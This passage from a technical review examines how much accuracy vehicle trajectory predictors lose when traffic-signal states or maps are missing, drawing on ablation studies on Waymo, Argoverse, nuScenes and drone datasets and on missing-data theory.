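A single "unknown" category may still be too coarse. The driving simulator SMARTS assigns the value 0 to both "unknown" and "off", so it does not distinguish hidden signals from dark ones. Mobilidata, a Flemish programme for connected traffic lights, documents messages with separate codes for "unavailable", such as during a power cut, and "no signal", such as outside operating hours. A predictor that received these codes could assign a more appropriate probability to a vehicle stopping and then going.

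### When the gap itself is evidence

Random blanking treats the loss of a light as pure chance, but on the road there is usually a cause, and the cause may be related to the colour. Suppose a self-driving vehicle is behind a truck that blocks its view of the light, and the target vehicle is in the next lane. Trucks stand still on red and drive away on green, so they block the view for longer on red. Say the light is red half the time, and a truck hides it in 30% of red moments and 10% of green ones. When the light is hidden, the chance of red is then

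$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.1}=75\%$$

A predictor that assumed even odds would give the target vehicle too small a chance of braking.

Whether this matters depends on what else the predictor receives. Data are "missing at random", in the standard terminology that Josse and colleagues set out, if the chance of a gap depends only on values that remain visible. If the predictor has the truck's track and can tell that it is standing at the line, the track already suggests red, and the blocked view may add nothing. If the software has dropped the truck from the input, the gap carries information that $X$ lacks. The formula then needs the gap as a further condition. Writing $M=1$ for "the light is missing",

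$$p(Y\mid X,M=1)=\sum_s p(Y\mid X,s)\,p(s\mid X,M=1)$$

*Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) derives this form and shows that it reduces to the ordinary formula when data are missing at random.

Data from a dark signal are not missing at random, since the state of the light causes the gap. Suppose one light in a thousand is dark, and the software fails to read one working light in a hundred despite a clear view. Then about 9% of the unread lights in clear view are dark, roughly 90 times the overall rate. Such a gap can improve a forecast if the network receives it as an input. In an extreme example from Bertsimas and colleagues, a value of 0 or 1 is missing exactly when it is 1, so knowing whether it is missing is enough to determine it.

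Even this formula assumes that drivers respond to a given colour in the same way whether or not the camera can read it. Fog breaks this assumption because it hides the light from the camera and also makes drivers slow down. Low sun can dazzle both the camera and the drivers. Josse and colleagues construct a case in which the outcome triples whenever the input is missing, and show that no method of filling in the input can recover the right prediction. The network needs a flag that marks the input as missing, and it has to learn from real gaps, because blanking a light in a clear-weather recording does not change how the drivers behaved.

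Recordings that already contain gaps complicate the comparison of the three networks. Deleting the light for the recording car's own approach gives a predictor trained on the Waymo data a blank where blanks were rare in training. *Marformer* (2026) makes the general point that hiding more values in incomplete data may not teach a model the right probabilities, because the remaining examples can be unrepresentative. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using different codes for non-random natural gaps and deliberate gaps, so that the network does not confuse them.

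In real data, signals also go missing in groups. A camera that cannot see the side road's lights usually misses all of them at once. If training blanks each light independently, a neighbouring light often stays visible and reveals the state of the hidden one. *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (Gautam, Lomeli and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of mismatch between missing inputs in training and at prediction time. Nguyen and colleagues report better results from blanking related inputs together when they are known to go missing together. For a trajectory predictor, that would mean hiding all the lights of an approach at once.

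## How much accuracy is lost without traffic-signal states

Removing traffic-signal states from a predictor's input raises its average error by about 1% on Waymo's recordings, but can make the error several times larger for a car near a changing light. Both can be true because few vehicles in a typical recording are close to a changing light.

The most direct way to measure the loss would be to take a recent predictor trained with signal states, remove them only at test time, and compare the errors. Such tests seem rare, and no clear example has turned up. Research groups more often train a second model without signal states, and some do not say whether they retrained.

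### What a retrained model can show

Let $E_{\text{full}}$ be the error of a model that receives the light, and $E_{\text{removed}}$ the error of the same model when the light is missing at test time. Let $E_{\text{retrained}}$ be the error of a model that learned to forecast without it. Then

$$E_{\text{removed}}-E_{\text{full}}=(E_{\text{retrained}}-E_{\text{full}})+(E_{\text{removed}}-E_{\text{retrained}})$$

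A retraining study measures how much accuracy signal states add compared with a model trained without them, which can learn to use other cues, such as a queue of stationary cars. A developer deciding whether to build a signal input needs this number. The study does not estimate the additional accuracy lost when a model trained with signal states has to predict without them.

A predictor trained with traffic-signal states will usually make larger errors when they are missing than one retrained without them, because the retrained model has learned to forecast without the light. A retraining study therefore gives a rough minimum for the accuracy a vehicle loses when its camera fails, though not a strict one, because the retrained model may have trained badly. The difference between the two models may also be small on data such as Waymo's, where the original model has already seen many blank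 lights in training.

Retraining a network with the same inputs can also change its accuracy slightly if it starts from different random values, so a difference of 1% or 2% means little unless the researchers repeat the training several times.

### About 1% on Waymo's recordings

The baseline experiments published with the Waymo dataset compare simple networks that each read one second of past motion and output six possible paths. The networks differ in whether they also use the map, the signal states and a model of how road users interact. Each version is trained separately, so those that don't use signal states are trained without them.

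For vehicles, adding signals to a network that already had the map reduced minADE over eight seconds from 1.54 to 1.52 metres. Adding them to a network that had both the map and interactions reduced it from 1.36 to 1.34 metres. The miss rate fell by one percentage point in both cases. Mean average precision, which takes the model's confidence into account, got slightly worse in the first case (0.19 to 0.18) and slightly better in the second (0.22 to 0.23). Adding interactions instead of signals to the map-only network reduced minADE by 0.18 metres.

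Signals helped no more in scenes chosen because two road users interact. Adding them to the map reduced minADE for vehicles by only 0.02 or 0.03 metres, from more than 2.4 metres. For pedestrians, the error rose from 2.39 to 2.69 metres. Signal information should not make pedestrians harder to predict, so some of these differences are probably noise or overfitting.

The gain is small partly because the signal state is often missing. About 68% of Waymo's scenarios include a junction with lights, and only 28.3% of the lane samples at those junctions have a known state. If the known states were spread evenly over the vehicles, about 19% of vehicles would have one, and an overall gain of 0.02 metres would mean a gain of about 0.10 metres for each of them. The actual share is uncertain because the cameras mostly record the lights on the recording car's own approach.

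minADE also hides some of the loss, because the six paths can cover both stopping and driving on. These were simple networks from 2021, too, and a stronger predictor might make better use of the light, or might need it less because it reads the surrounding traffic better.

### One junction in Ann Arbor

In *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles*, Oh and Peng avoided missing signal states by studying a single junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside equipment supplied the exact state of the light. They used 502,253 observations from 50 cars, collected over 27 months of everyday driving. The cars recorded their own GPS position and the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front. Oh and Peng included only cars going straight through the junction and forecast only their position along the road.

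Their network does not output a path directly. It takes two seconds of the car's speed and distance to the light, the gap to the vehicle in front, the light's colour, the time since the colour last changed, and the time of day. From these it predicts the driver's acceleration $a_n$ over the next 0.2 seconds. The speed $v$ and position $x$ then follow from

$$v_{n+1}=v_n+a_n\,\Delta t,\qquad x_{n+1}=x_n+\tfrac{1}{2}(v_n+v_{n+1})\,\Delta t$$

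where $\Delta t$ is 0.2 seconds. Repeating this 25 times gives a five-second forecast. Each step starts from the result of the last, so early mistakes grow.

Oh and Peng also ran a retraining study, in which they separately trained one version with both the traffic light and the vehicle in front, one with only the light, one with only the vehicle, and one with neither. The versions with the light receive its true colours for the whole forecast period, so the comparison measures the value of knowing its future colours as well as its current one.

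That is more than a camera can provide. In one of their recordings, a car is waiting 13 metres from a red light. The light turns green 0.35 seconds after the forecast begins, and the car drives away. A predictor with a perfect camera reading would have received "red" when the forecast began, which supports a forecast that the car stays where it is.

The test set has 3,111 driving snippets, grouped by what the traffic light did during the forecast. The table gives the average position error in metres at the end of the forecast. Forecasts are five seconds long in every row except the last, where they are fifteen.

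| Light during forecast | Snippets | Light and vehicle in front | Light only | Vehicle in front only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 688 | 3.28 | 2.34 | 4.47 | 3.51 |
| Red | 1,909 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 6.74 |
| Green to yellow | 68 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 5.01 | 2.59 |
| Yellow to red | 81 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.98 | 2.29 |
| Red to green | 362 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 8.53 |
| Green, yellow, red (15 s) | 32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 14.65 | 104.81 |

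The snippet counts add up to 3,140 rather than 3,111. They would match if the last row had 3 snippets instead of 32, so the largest errors in the table, 14.65 and 104.81 metres, may come from only three snippets.

Oh and Peng report that errors in five-second predictions are roughly 1.5 to 30 times smaller when the model receives the traffic-light state. The factor of 30 comes from cases where the light changes from red to green and the model has no data on the vehicle in front. Without the light state, the error in these cases rises from 0.28 to 8.53 metres. When the model has data on the vehicle in front, the error rises only from 0.36 to 0.50 metres. Predictors in self-driving vehicles normally receive data on the surrounding traffic, so the smaller increase is more relevant to them.

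However, the table may understate how much accuracy is lost without the light. To forecast the car's path, the model also needs a forecast of the vehicle in front, and the only method the paper describes for producing one uses the light's future colours. If the version without the light also used those forecasts, it still received some signal information through them.

According to Oh and Peng, a predictor cannot infer the light's state from the vehicle in front when there is no such vehicle, when it is far ahead, or when it is close but the light is about to change. In the last case, its driver has not reacted yet, so its motion still reflects the old colour. The green-to-yellow row fits this explanation. Without the light's state, the error rises from 1.24 to 5.01 metres, which is worse than the 2.59 metres of the model that is given neither the light's state nor the vehicle in front. A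 vehicle in front that is still cruising seems to mislead the predictor about what the vehicle behind it will do.

In the yellow-to-red row, by contrast, removing the light's state makes almost no difference when the model has the vehicle in front (2.00 against 1.98 metres), although the paper reports that the models with the light's state do better in every sequence. The difference is probably small because the two seconds of past motion often fall within the yellow phase, when many drivers have already begun to brake or have kept going.

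Part of the measured loss also comes from the predictor's design. All four versions output a single path and are trained on squared error, which favours a compromise between stopping and going when the colour is unknown. Even the light's full timetable does not always determine whether a driver will stop. In one recording of a car approaching on yellow, the single-path model with signal data predicted a stop, but the driver crossed after the light had turned red. A second model, which outputs a probability distribution with two components, included both stopping and crossing.

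### Ablations on drone recordings

Later studies forecast movement in two dimensions for many vehicles at once. *Video Killed the HD-Map* (Liu, Lioutas and colleagues, 2023) tests a raster predictor that uses an aerial photograph as its map, with each traffic light drawn as a coloured bar at the stop line. The vehicle data come from drone recordings, mostly in Canada, cut into four-second segments. The model takes up to the first second of each segment as input and outputs six samples of how all the vehicles move.

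Liu and colleagues then compared results with and without the coloured bars, using only locations where the light states were available. Including the lights reduced minADE by 12%, from 0.42 to 0.37 metres, and the final error from 0.88 to 0.77 metres. The collision rate, which measures how often predicted vehicles overlap, fell by just over 15%, from 0.013 to 0.011. They do not say whether they retrained the model without the lights. If they only erased the bars at test time, the input would have looked like a junction without signals, and the result would be a rare example of the direct test.

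The gain is much larger than on Waymo's data, even though the forecasts are shorter, probably in large part because the test is restricted to places with known lights. The lower collision rate makes sense for a model that forecasts vehicles together, because it can infer from the lights which streams of traffic cannot move at the same time. But the absolute change is small, at about two in a thousand vehicle positions, and the authors report no repeated training runs.

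Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a much larger effect in *KI-GAN*. Their predictor processes past positions, speed and acceleration, vehicle type and size, and signal states in separate parts of the network, called encoders. They trained and tested it on drone recordings of one junction in Tianjin, China, where the lights for opposite directions always match, so a single code from 1 to 5 describes all the lights. Removing the signal encoder raised the average displacement error over six seconds from 0.05 to 0.52, and the final error from 0.12 to 1.13. Removing the speed encoder or the vehicle-type encoder instead raised the average error to no more than 0.14.

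A tenfold increase would make the light far more important than the other studies suggest, but there is reason to doubt that all of it comes from lost information. Wei and colleagues also tested two existing predictors, FJMP and Trajectron++, which used only trajectories and scored 0.27 and 0.37, both better than KI-GAN without its signal encoder. If KI-GAN had lost only the signal information, it should have been able to do about as well. Wei and colleagues do not say whether they retrained it after removing the encoder. If they did not, part of the increase would be the second bracket of the earlier formula, the error added by a gap that the network never trained for. If they did, the remaining network may simply be a weak predictor.

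*Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) isolates the signal encoder in an ablation and reports a benefit of 2.61% to 7.44%. Other results are harder to use as estimates of the loss. *D2-TPred* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average errors more than 20% below those of other algorithms on a dataset of traffic at lights, but those algorithms differ from it in much more than their access to signals. Kumar and colleagues found that training their network to predict the state of the light as a side task slightly improved its trajectories, but adding that task is different from removing the light.

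### Why average error understates the loss

In the Ann Arbor results, the average increase in error understates how much accuracy is lost when the light changes from green to yellow. For the versions that see the vehicle in front, the average final error across the five-second rows of the table, weighted by number of snippets, is 1.04 metres with the signal state and 1.75 metres without it, an increase of 0.71 metres. In the green-to-yellow snippets alone, the increase is 3.77 metres, but they make up only 2.2% of the total, so they hardly affect the average.

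More than 60% of the snippets are from steady red lights, when most cars are stopped or about to stop and are easy to forecast with or without the signal. Wei and colleagues note that more than half of the vehicles at their junction were also stationary or slow, which keeps every model's errors low. Errors for moving cars can be much larger. In the earlier example of a car approaching at 12 m/s, assuming the wrong signal colour puts the forecast off by 22.5 metres after five seconds. But if this happens to one vehicle in a hundred, the average final error rises by only 0.23 metres.

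Averaging over time hides more of the loss. Suppose a light changes $c$ seconds into a forecast of $T$ seconds, and the driver starts braking at a constant rate $a$ that the predictor does not expect. From then on, the error grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}a(t-c)^2$. Dividing its average over the whole forecast by its final value gives

$$\frac{\frac{1}{T}\int_c^T \tfrac{1}{2}a(t-c)^2\,dt}{\tfrac{1}{2}a(T-c)^2}=\frac{T-c}{3T}$$

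If a change occurs two seconds into a five-second forecast, the time-averaged error is a fifth of the final error. The green-to-yellow snippets are close to this ratio, as removing the signal state adds 0.73 metres to the time-averaged error and 3.77 metres to the final error. In Waymo's eight-second forecasts, the time-averaged error would be only an eighth of the final error for a change after five seconds.

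Oh and Peng partly correct for this with a time-weighted error, which multiplies the error at each step by the time since the start of the forecast. They also sort the results by light sequence, which is more informative because it separates the vehicles whose forecasts needed the signal from those whose forecasts did not.

### Low error and red lights

A predictor that receives the signal states can have a low average error and still forecast that cars will run red lights. Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues at the University of Florida looked for this behaviour in two predictors in *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025). They trained both on 36 hours of traffic from a simulation of a real junction, in which every vehicle obeyed the lights.

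They then ran a closed-loop test. The simulator controlled each new vehicle for two seconds, and then the predictor's forecasts moved it until it left the scene. Each predictor handled 1,026 vehicles in just over an hour of simulated time. Both predictors received the signal states throughout, so the test does not measure the effect of removing those states.

Instead of distance to a recorded path, Ranjan and colleagues counted undesired behaviour:

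- A red-light violation is a vehicle that crosses on red. They did not allow right turns on red.
- A mid-intersection stoppage is a vehicle that moves at 8 km/h or less for at least two seconds inside the junction.
- A pre-stopbar stoppage is a vehicle that has a green light and a clear road but approaches the stop line at less than 0.5 m/s on average.
- A time-to-collision encounter is a pair of vehicles that would collide within four seconds at their current speeds. The time is $d/|v_1-v_2|$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their speeds.

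With the first predictor, 156 vehicles (15.2%) ran red lights and 214 (20.8%) failed to set off properly on green. With the second, which also received a better description of each vehicle's position in the junction, 152 (14.8%) ran red lights and 197 (19.2%) hesitated on green. The added position information cut stoppages inside the junction from 47 to 1 but barely changed how well vehicles obeyed the lights. Both predictors had reached low errors on the usual distance measures before the test.

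The overall rate of 15% is an average across three approaches. All 152 of the second predictor's red-light violations were on the westbound approach, where they involved about 44% of the vehicles. The other two approaches had no violations but accounted for 193 of the 197 vehicles that hesitated on green. A planner that relied on this predictor would too often have expected westbound cars to run a red light and cars on the other two approaches to hesitate on green.

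The group's next model, Enactor, allows a more direct comparison of distance error and behaviour. Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections*, tested it against their earlier predictor, IntTrajSim, at two simulated junctions. Enactor always receives the signal states, so this is not a signal ablation either. At the second junction, IntTrajSim had a slightly lower average error over two seconds (0.122 metres against 0.128), but in the closed-loop test it ran 278 red lights and Enactor ran one.

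Enactor's good record depends on an input unrelated to the signal, the position of the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. Without this input, its vehicles ran 199 red lights at the first junction instead of 5. Ranjan and colleagues observed that these vehicles slowed down for red lights but often overshot the stop line. They still took 27.2 seconds on average to pass through the scene, close to the correct 28.2. A count of red-light violations therefore includes failures to stop in the right place, so if the count rose after the signal was removed, researchers would need to check whether vehicles had failed to slow down or had overshot the line.

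Such counts can also show a benefit that an overall score misses. *DriveZero* (2026) studies a driving policy, a network that chooses the vehicle's own actions rather than forecasting those of others. Giving the policy the state of the lights improved its score in all six nuPlan test settings. Adding a training reward for stopping at red reduced its red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03% of the scenes in which the recorded human driver had complied. The reward also lowered all six overall scores, because nuPlan's score does not include red-light violations.

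A signal ablation that reported these counts alongside minADE, separately for each light sequence, would show the loss much better. It would also need signal states recorded independently of the traffic. When Ranjan and colleagues tested Enactor on an hour of real video, they inferred the signal phases from how the vehicles moved. Such labels can leak future motion, so removing them could make the signal look more valuable than it is.

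## How much accuracy is lost without the map

When a predictor trained with a map runs without one, its average error can roughly double. Including examples without a map in the training data removes between half and nearly nine tenths of that increase. Some recent predictors instead infer the road layout from camera and lidar data, and on some public data they are as accurate as predictors that use a map.

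Direct tests of missing information are rare for traffic signals, but one exists for maps. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) trained predictors on Waymo's data with the map, then removed all road information from the test data and compared the errors. They chose this failure because they had encountered it when running predictors in a real vehicle.

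### Removing the road at test time

Two of their four predictors, MotionCNN and MultiPath++, use the map. MotionCNN is the raster model described earlier, and MultiPath++ takes the road as lists of numbers. Of the other two, one extends the target's current velocity in a straight line. The other is an LSTM, a network that processes the target's past track one step at a time and receives no information about the road or other road users.

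The test data contained 54,903 vehicles, 6,958 pedestrians and 1,784 cyclists. Each forecast covered eight seconds, the usual length for Waymo data. Waymo selects these road users for their varied behaviour, so they are harder to forecast than average traffic. The table gives minADE in metres, averaged over all these road users. Pedestrians depend less on the road layout than cars do, so the loss of accuracy for vehicles alone is probably somewhat larger.

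| Predictor | Training data | Map present | Map removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCNN | Always with map | 1.39 | 2.93 |
| MotionCNN | Half without map | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| MultiPath++ | Always with map | 1.34 | 2.30 |
| MultiPath++ | Half without map | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| LSTM | Uses no map | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| Constant velocity | None needed | 8.83 | 8.83 |

Without the map, MotionCNN's error rose by 111% and MultiPath++'s by 72%, and some of the forecast paths left the road. Blanking MotionCNN's map layers would also have removed the traffic lights, but this should hardly change the result because signals have very little effect on the average error on Waymo's data.

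Other input failures increased the error more than losing the map did. With the map intact but only a single observation of each road user, MotionCNN's error was 3.96 metres and MultiPath++'s was 2.49 metres. When the target's last heading was wrong by 90 degrees, which rotates the whole scene before the network receives it, both models' errors were around 20 metres.

### What retraining recovers

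Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues then trained new versions on the original data plus a copy with the roads removed, so that half the examples had no map. This makes it possible to split the loss in the way described for signals. For MotionCNN,

$$\underbrace{2.93-1.39}_{1.54}=\underbrace{(1.59-1.39)}_{0.20}+\underbrace{(2.93-1.59)}_{1.34}$$

Only 0.20 metres of the loss comes from missing map information that the retrained network could not recover from its other inputs. The other 1.34 metres, or 87%, arose because the original network had never been trained on blank maps. This fits the earlier evidence from photographs that convolutional networks perform poorly when parts of an image are blanked out. For MultiPath++, the two parts are almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.49 metres. The split is approximate because the retrained networks still had a map in half of their training examples, and a network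 trained entirely without maps might do better or worse.

Retraining made MultiPath++ less accurate when the map was present, raising its error from 1.34 to 1.56 metres, or 16%, while MotionCNN's error fell by 3%. The 3% change could easily be chance, but the 16% change is less likely to be. Judged on average error alone, the retrained MultiPath++ would be the better choice only where the map is missing more than about 31% of the time. A developer with enough memory and computing power could avoid this trade-off by keeping both versions in the vehicle and switching when the map is missing.

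The retrained results also show that the two map-blind baselines are a poor guide to the value of a map. The gap between the LSTM's error of 5.16 metres and MotionCNN's 1.39 cannot be attributed to the map alone, because the LSTM also lacks the other road users and outputs only one path, while MotionCNN outputs several and is scored on the closest. MotionCNN retrained without any road information has an error of 1.59 metres, which is a much better indication of what a predictor can do without a map.

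### Forecasts that improved

Some forecasts became more accurate when the road was removed from the input, even forecasts from networks that had always trained with it. The retrained MotionCNN's forecasts improved in about half of the cases, but its average error still rose by 0.24 metres, so the harm must be concentrated in a minority of road users whose forecasts got much worse.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take the improvements as a sign that the networks may not have learned how the elements of a scene are really related. They may be right, but some predictions would improve even with a well-trained network. Removing an input shifts all the predicted paths a little, and some land closer to the recorded path by chance. Where the map hardly matters, as for a car cruising along a straight road, roughly half of the predictions should improve and half should get worse. A map can also make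 a prediction worse when a driver does something the map does not show, such as turning into an unmapped driveway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to retrain the network from different random starting values and check whether the same cases improve.

### Losing part of the map

A gap in the map can reduce accuracy more than its size suggests if it falls where the target vehicle is about to drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on Argoverse 1, where predictors use two seconds of past motion to forecast the next three. They randomly deleted up to 10% of the map locations around the path the vehicle actually took, without retraining the predictors.

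The errors of two predictors, DenseTNT and PRIME, grew to several times their original size when map information was missing. DenseTNT uses the map to choose likely endpoints, and PRIME searches it for reachable paths and generates trajectories along them. If the lane the driver takes is missing from the map, neither can easily propose a trajectory along it.

The third predictor, PiH, was the researchers' own, and its errors rose by only 20% to 30%. It considers 80 candidate paths for each vehicle. Sixteen follow mapped lanes, and the other 64 are typical path shapes taken from recorded driving, which remain available when part of the map is missing. These shapes helped even with a complete map, reducing PiH's average final error from 1.29 to 1.20 metres. With a complete map, DenseTNT was still more accurate at the endpoint, with an error of 1.05 metres, so its close dependence on the map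 has a benefit.

Losing the distant part of a map matters much less. *BEVTraj* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varied how far the map reached from the self-driving vehicle. Cutting the range from 100 to 30 metres raised the error of DeMo, an attention-based predictor, from 0.81 to 0.91 metres over six seconds on Argoverse 2's sensor recordings. On nuScenes, the same cut slightly lowered Wayformer's error, from 1.42 to 1.40 metres.

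### Outdated and misplaced maps

Liao, Doshi and colleagues (2023) report in *OSM vs HD Maps* that construction on the University of California San Diego campus moved lane markings and changed parts of the road network within a short time. These changes made the HD map for the university's self-driving vehicles obsolete, despite the effort that had gone into making and maintaining it.

According to *M3TR* (2024), real map changes are so rare in public data that researchers have to create artificial ones, and most of these do not match what the sensors recorded at the same spot. We found no measurement of how much accuracy a trajectory predictor loses when its map is actually outdated.

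The closest evidence comes from networks that build maps rather than forecast traffic. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a network that uses sensor data to add detail to a coarse navigation map. Deleting lines from the coarse map at test time lowered accuracy, and with more than 70% of the lines gone, the network was less accurate than with no coarse map at all. It relied on the map so heavily that it sometimes left out roads visible to its sensors. Deleting 10% of the lines during training made the network more robust and reduced its accuracy only slightly when the map was complete. A predictor could fail in the same way, because an incomplete map looks like a complete map of a place with fewer roads.

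Lanes from a correct map also appear in the wrong place if the vehicle misjudges its own position or heading. *D2HDMap* (2026) points out that heading errors are especially harmful for distant parts of the map. At 50 metres, a one-degree error shifts a lane by about 0.9 metres, roughly a quarter of its width. At 100 metres, the shift is half a lane, which may be enough to put a car on the wrong side of a lane line.

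### Coarse maps as a substitute

OpenStreetMap (OSM), a free map maintained largely by volunteers, covers far more roads than any HD map. It shows how roads connect but not precisely where their lanes are. Liao and colleagues gave HiVT, an attention-based predictor, either OSM data, an HD map or no map, and compared its six-second forecasts on Argoverse 2.

The minADE was 0.93 metres with an HD map, 1.04 metres with OSM and 1.66 metres with no map, so the coarser OSM map recovered about 84% of the HD map's benefit. The final error was 1.88, 2.24 and 4.12 metres, respectively. For the first three seconds, OSM was almost as good as the HD map. The HD map's extra detail clearly improved predictions for cars, buses and motorcycles but made little difference for pedestrians and cyclists.

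These figures are for a map that reaches 125 metres from the target vehicle. With a reach of 100 metres, the error with OSM was 1.38 metres, while the error with the HD map was still 0.94. Liao and colleagues suggest that a sparse map benefits more from wider coverage. The effect is surprisingly large, because a car has to average more than 60 km/h to travel more than 100 metres in six seconds. Some of it may be variation between training runs, so the benefit of a coarse map could be smaller than the best figure indicates.

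Missing labels also caused errors. In one scene, a car stood to the left of its road, ready to turn at a junction. HiVT predicted the turn when it used the HD map. OSM recorded no stop sign or traffic light there, so the software did not label the place as a junction, and HiVT predicted no turn when it used the OSM map.

### Maps built while driving

A vehicle can also draw its own map from camera and lidar data as it drives. On nuScenes, the predictor mmTransformer had a minADE over three seconds of 0.91 metres with past tracks alone, 0.83 metres with a map that a network drew from the sensor data, and 0.78 metres with the dataset's hand-made map. The drawn map therefore gave a little under two thirds of the hand-made map's benefit. It gave a larger share of the benefit on miss rate, which was 19.6% with no map, 18.2% with the drawn map and 18.0% with the hand-made map. The difference in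 miss rate between the two maps is about 11 of the 5,460 test cases.

Reports disagree on whether maps built while driving can entirely replace surveyed ones. *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests by Gu and others on nuScenes in which DenseTNT's three-second forecasts were more accurate with a map from the network MapTRv2 than with the HD map. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (Wan, Keen and Vinel, 2026) cites work by Xu and others in which curated HD maps consistently gave better results than maps built while driving. The length of the forecast may explain part of the disagreement. In three seconds a car mostly stays on road already visible to its sensors, whereas a longer forecast may depend on a junction still out of view.

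The maps a vehicle draws as it drives also change from one moment to the next. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) shows a vehicle whose view of a junction is blocked by the car in front. The vehicle's map omits the junction, and the system wrongly predicts that the car in front will turn left. One frame later, the junction appears on the map and the system corrects the forecast. A planner would have received two quite different forecasts although nothing on the road had changed.

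It should help if the mapping network also reports how sure it is of each line. Most do not, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, which describes research where adding this uncertainty improved forecasts by up to 15%. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, looked at when it helps. For each scene they calculated

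$$\Delta\theta=|\theta_1-\theta_2|$$

where $\theta_1$ is how far the recording vehicle turned in the past two seconds and $\theta_2$ how far it turns in the next two. A value near zero means that it is driving straight or turning steadily. In the 52% of scenes with the lowest values, adding map uncertainty made forecasts very slightly worse (0.349 metres instead of 0.347). It helped when the vehicle was about to change course, as when a straight road becomes a bend. In those scenes the past track is a poor guide to the future, and the predictor has to rely more on the map.

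### How large the gap is now

For three-second forecasts, the best predictors that use only past tracks are now close to older predictors that use a map. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a minADE of 0.72 metres on Argoverse 1 for its map-free model, GCERT, and 0.71 metres for the best map-based models in its comparison. One of these, LaneGCN, dates from 2020, so better network design has taken about five years to nearly make up for the missing map. Without its map module, LaneGCN's minADE rises to 0.79 metres.

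Predicting the endpoint is still harder without a map. GCERT's final error is 1.13 metres, compared with 0.99 for the best map-based model, and its miss rate is 12%, compared with 9%. A three-second forecast also gives a car little time to reach a turn that its past motion does not yet show. HiVT's large loss of accuracy over six seconds suggests that results like GCERT's would not hold for longer forecasts, although HiVT is an older design and a newer one might do better.

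Other predictors use sensor data without a stored map. BEVTraj, built by Kong and colleagues, combines camera and lidar data into a bird's-eye view and learns which parts of it matter for each target. The table compares it with predictors that use an HD map reaching 50 metres from the self-driving vehicle, and with two that use only tracks. It gives each predictor's minADE, the average distance in metres between the actual path and the closest of five predicted paths over six seconds.

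| Predictor | Source of road information | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAT-Pred | None | 2.29 | 1.49 |
| GATraj | None | 1.86 | 0.82 |
| BEVTraj | Cameras and lidar | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Autobot | HD map | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| Wayformer | HD map | 1.36 | 0.84 |
| MTR | HD map | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| DeMo | HD map | 1.28 | 0.77 |

On nuScenes, BEVTraj, which uses no map, is more accurate than every map-based predictor, and the two predictors that use only tracks are far behind. On Argoverse 2, it is less accurate than DeMo, and GATraj, which has no information about the road, does about as well as BEVTraj. When the models predict ten paths instead of five, BEVTraj's error on Argoverse 2 is 46% higher than DeMo's. Network design evidently affects accuracy as much as the map does, so ranking different models cannot isolate the map's effect.

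The choice of test cases also favours sensors. Kong and colleagues kept only targets that spend at least 80% of the forecast within 35 metres of the self-driving vehicle along each axis, where cameras and lidar work well. BEVTraj also runs without a map but still needs map data for training, because its sensor network was trained to label roads in the bird's-eye view before the forecasting training began.

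A newer model that also uses cameras and lidar, *SIPTraj* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), does better still, with a reported minADE of 1.14 metres on nuScenes without the filter on distance. The best map-based model in the paper's comparison, MTR, has 1.29. MTR's figures there are identical to those that Kong and colleagues give for it with a 50-metre map, and with a 100-metre map it reaches 1.27. On Argoverse 2, SIPTraj has a lower minADE than MTR (0.74 metres against 0.79) but a higher final error for its top-ranked path (4.84 against 4.64), which matters more to a planner that acts on the most likely forecast.

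Losing a stored map therefore need not reduce accuracy, as long as the sensors have a clear view and the predictor was designed to use them. These comparisons did not test whether BEVTraj or SIPTraj would do better with a map as well, but Kong and colleagues expect that combining sensor data with a map would improve the forecasts further.

Developers can also use a map only in training. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) uses the map in the training loss but never as an input, so the trained network doesn't need a map to make predictions. Another option is distillation, in which a network without a map learns to imitate one that has it.

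### Where a vehicle goes and when

A missing map mainly makes it harder to forecast where a vehicle can go, while a missing signal mainly makes it harder to forecast when it will get there. PiH separates the two questions explicitly. It first chooses a path, then a goal, which is the point on that path where the vehicle will be at the end of the forecast:

$$p(\text{path},\text{goal}\mid X)=p(\text{path}\mid X)\;p(\text{goal}\mid\text{path},X)$$

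The map mainly helps predict the path a car will follow, and the traffic light mainly helps predict how far along that path it will get. Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s is just entering a bend with a radius of 60 metres. A predictor that has no information about the bend and projects a straight path is about 11 metres off after three seconds. Almost all of that error is sideways, so the predicted position may be on the pavement or in the oncoming lane. If the predictor instead assumes the wrong signal colour on a straight road, the predicted position is in the correct lane but too far forward or back.

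The roles of the map and the signal overlap. The map contains the stop line, which determines where a braking car will stop, and a green left-turn arrow is evidence about the car's path. A predictor that loses the map may also be unable to use the signal.

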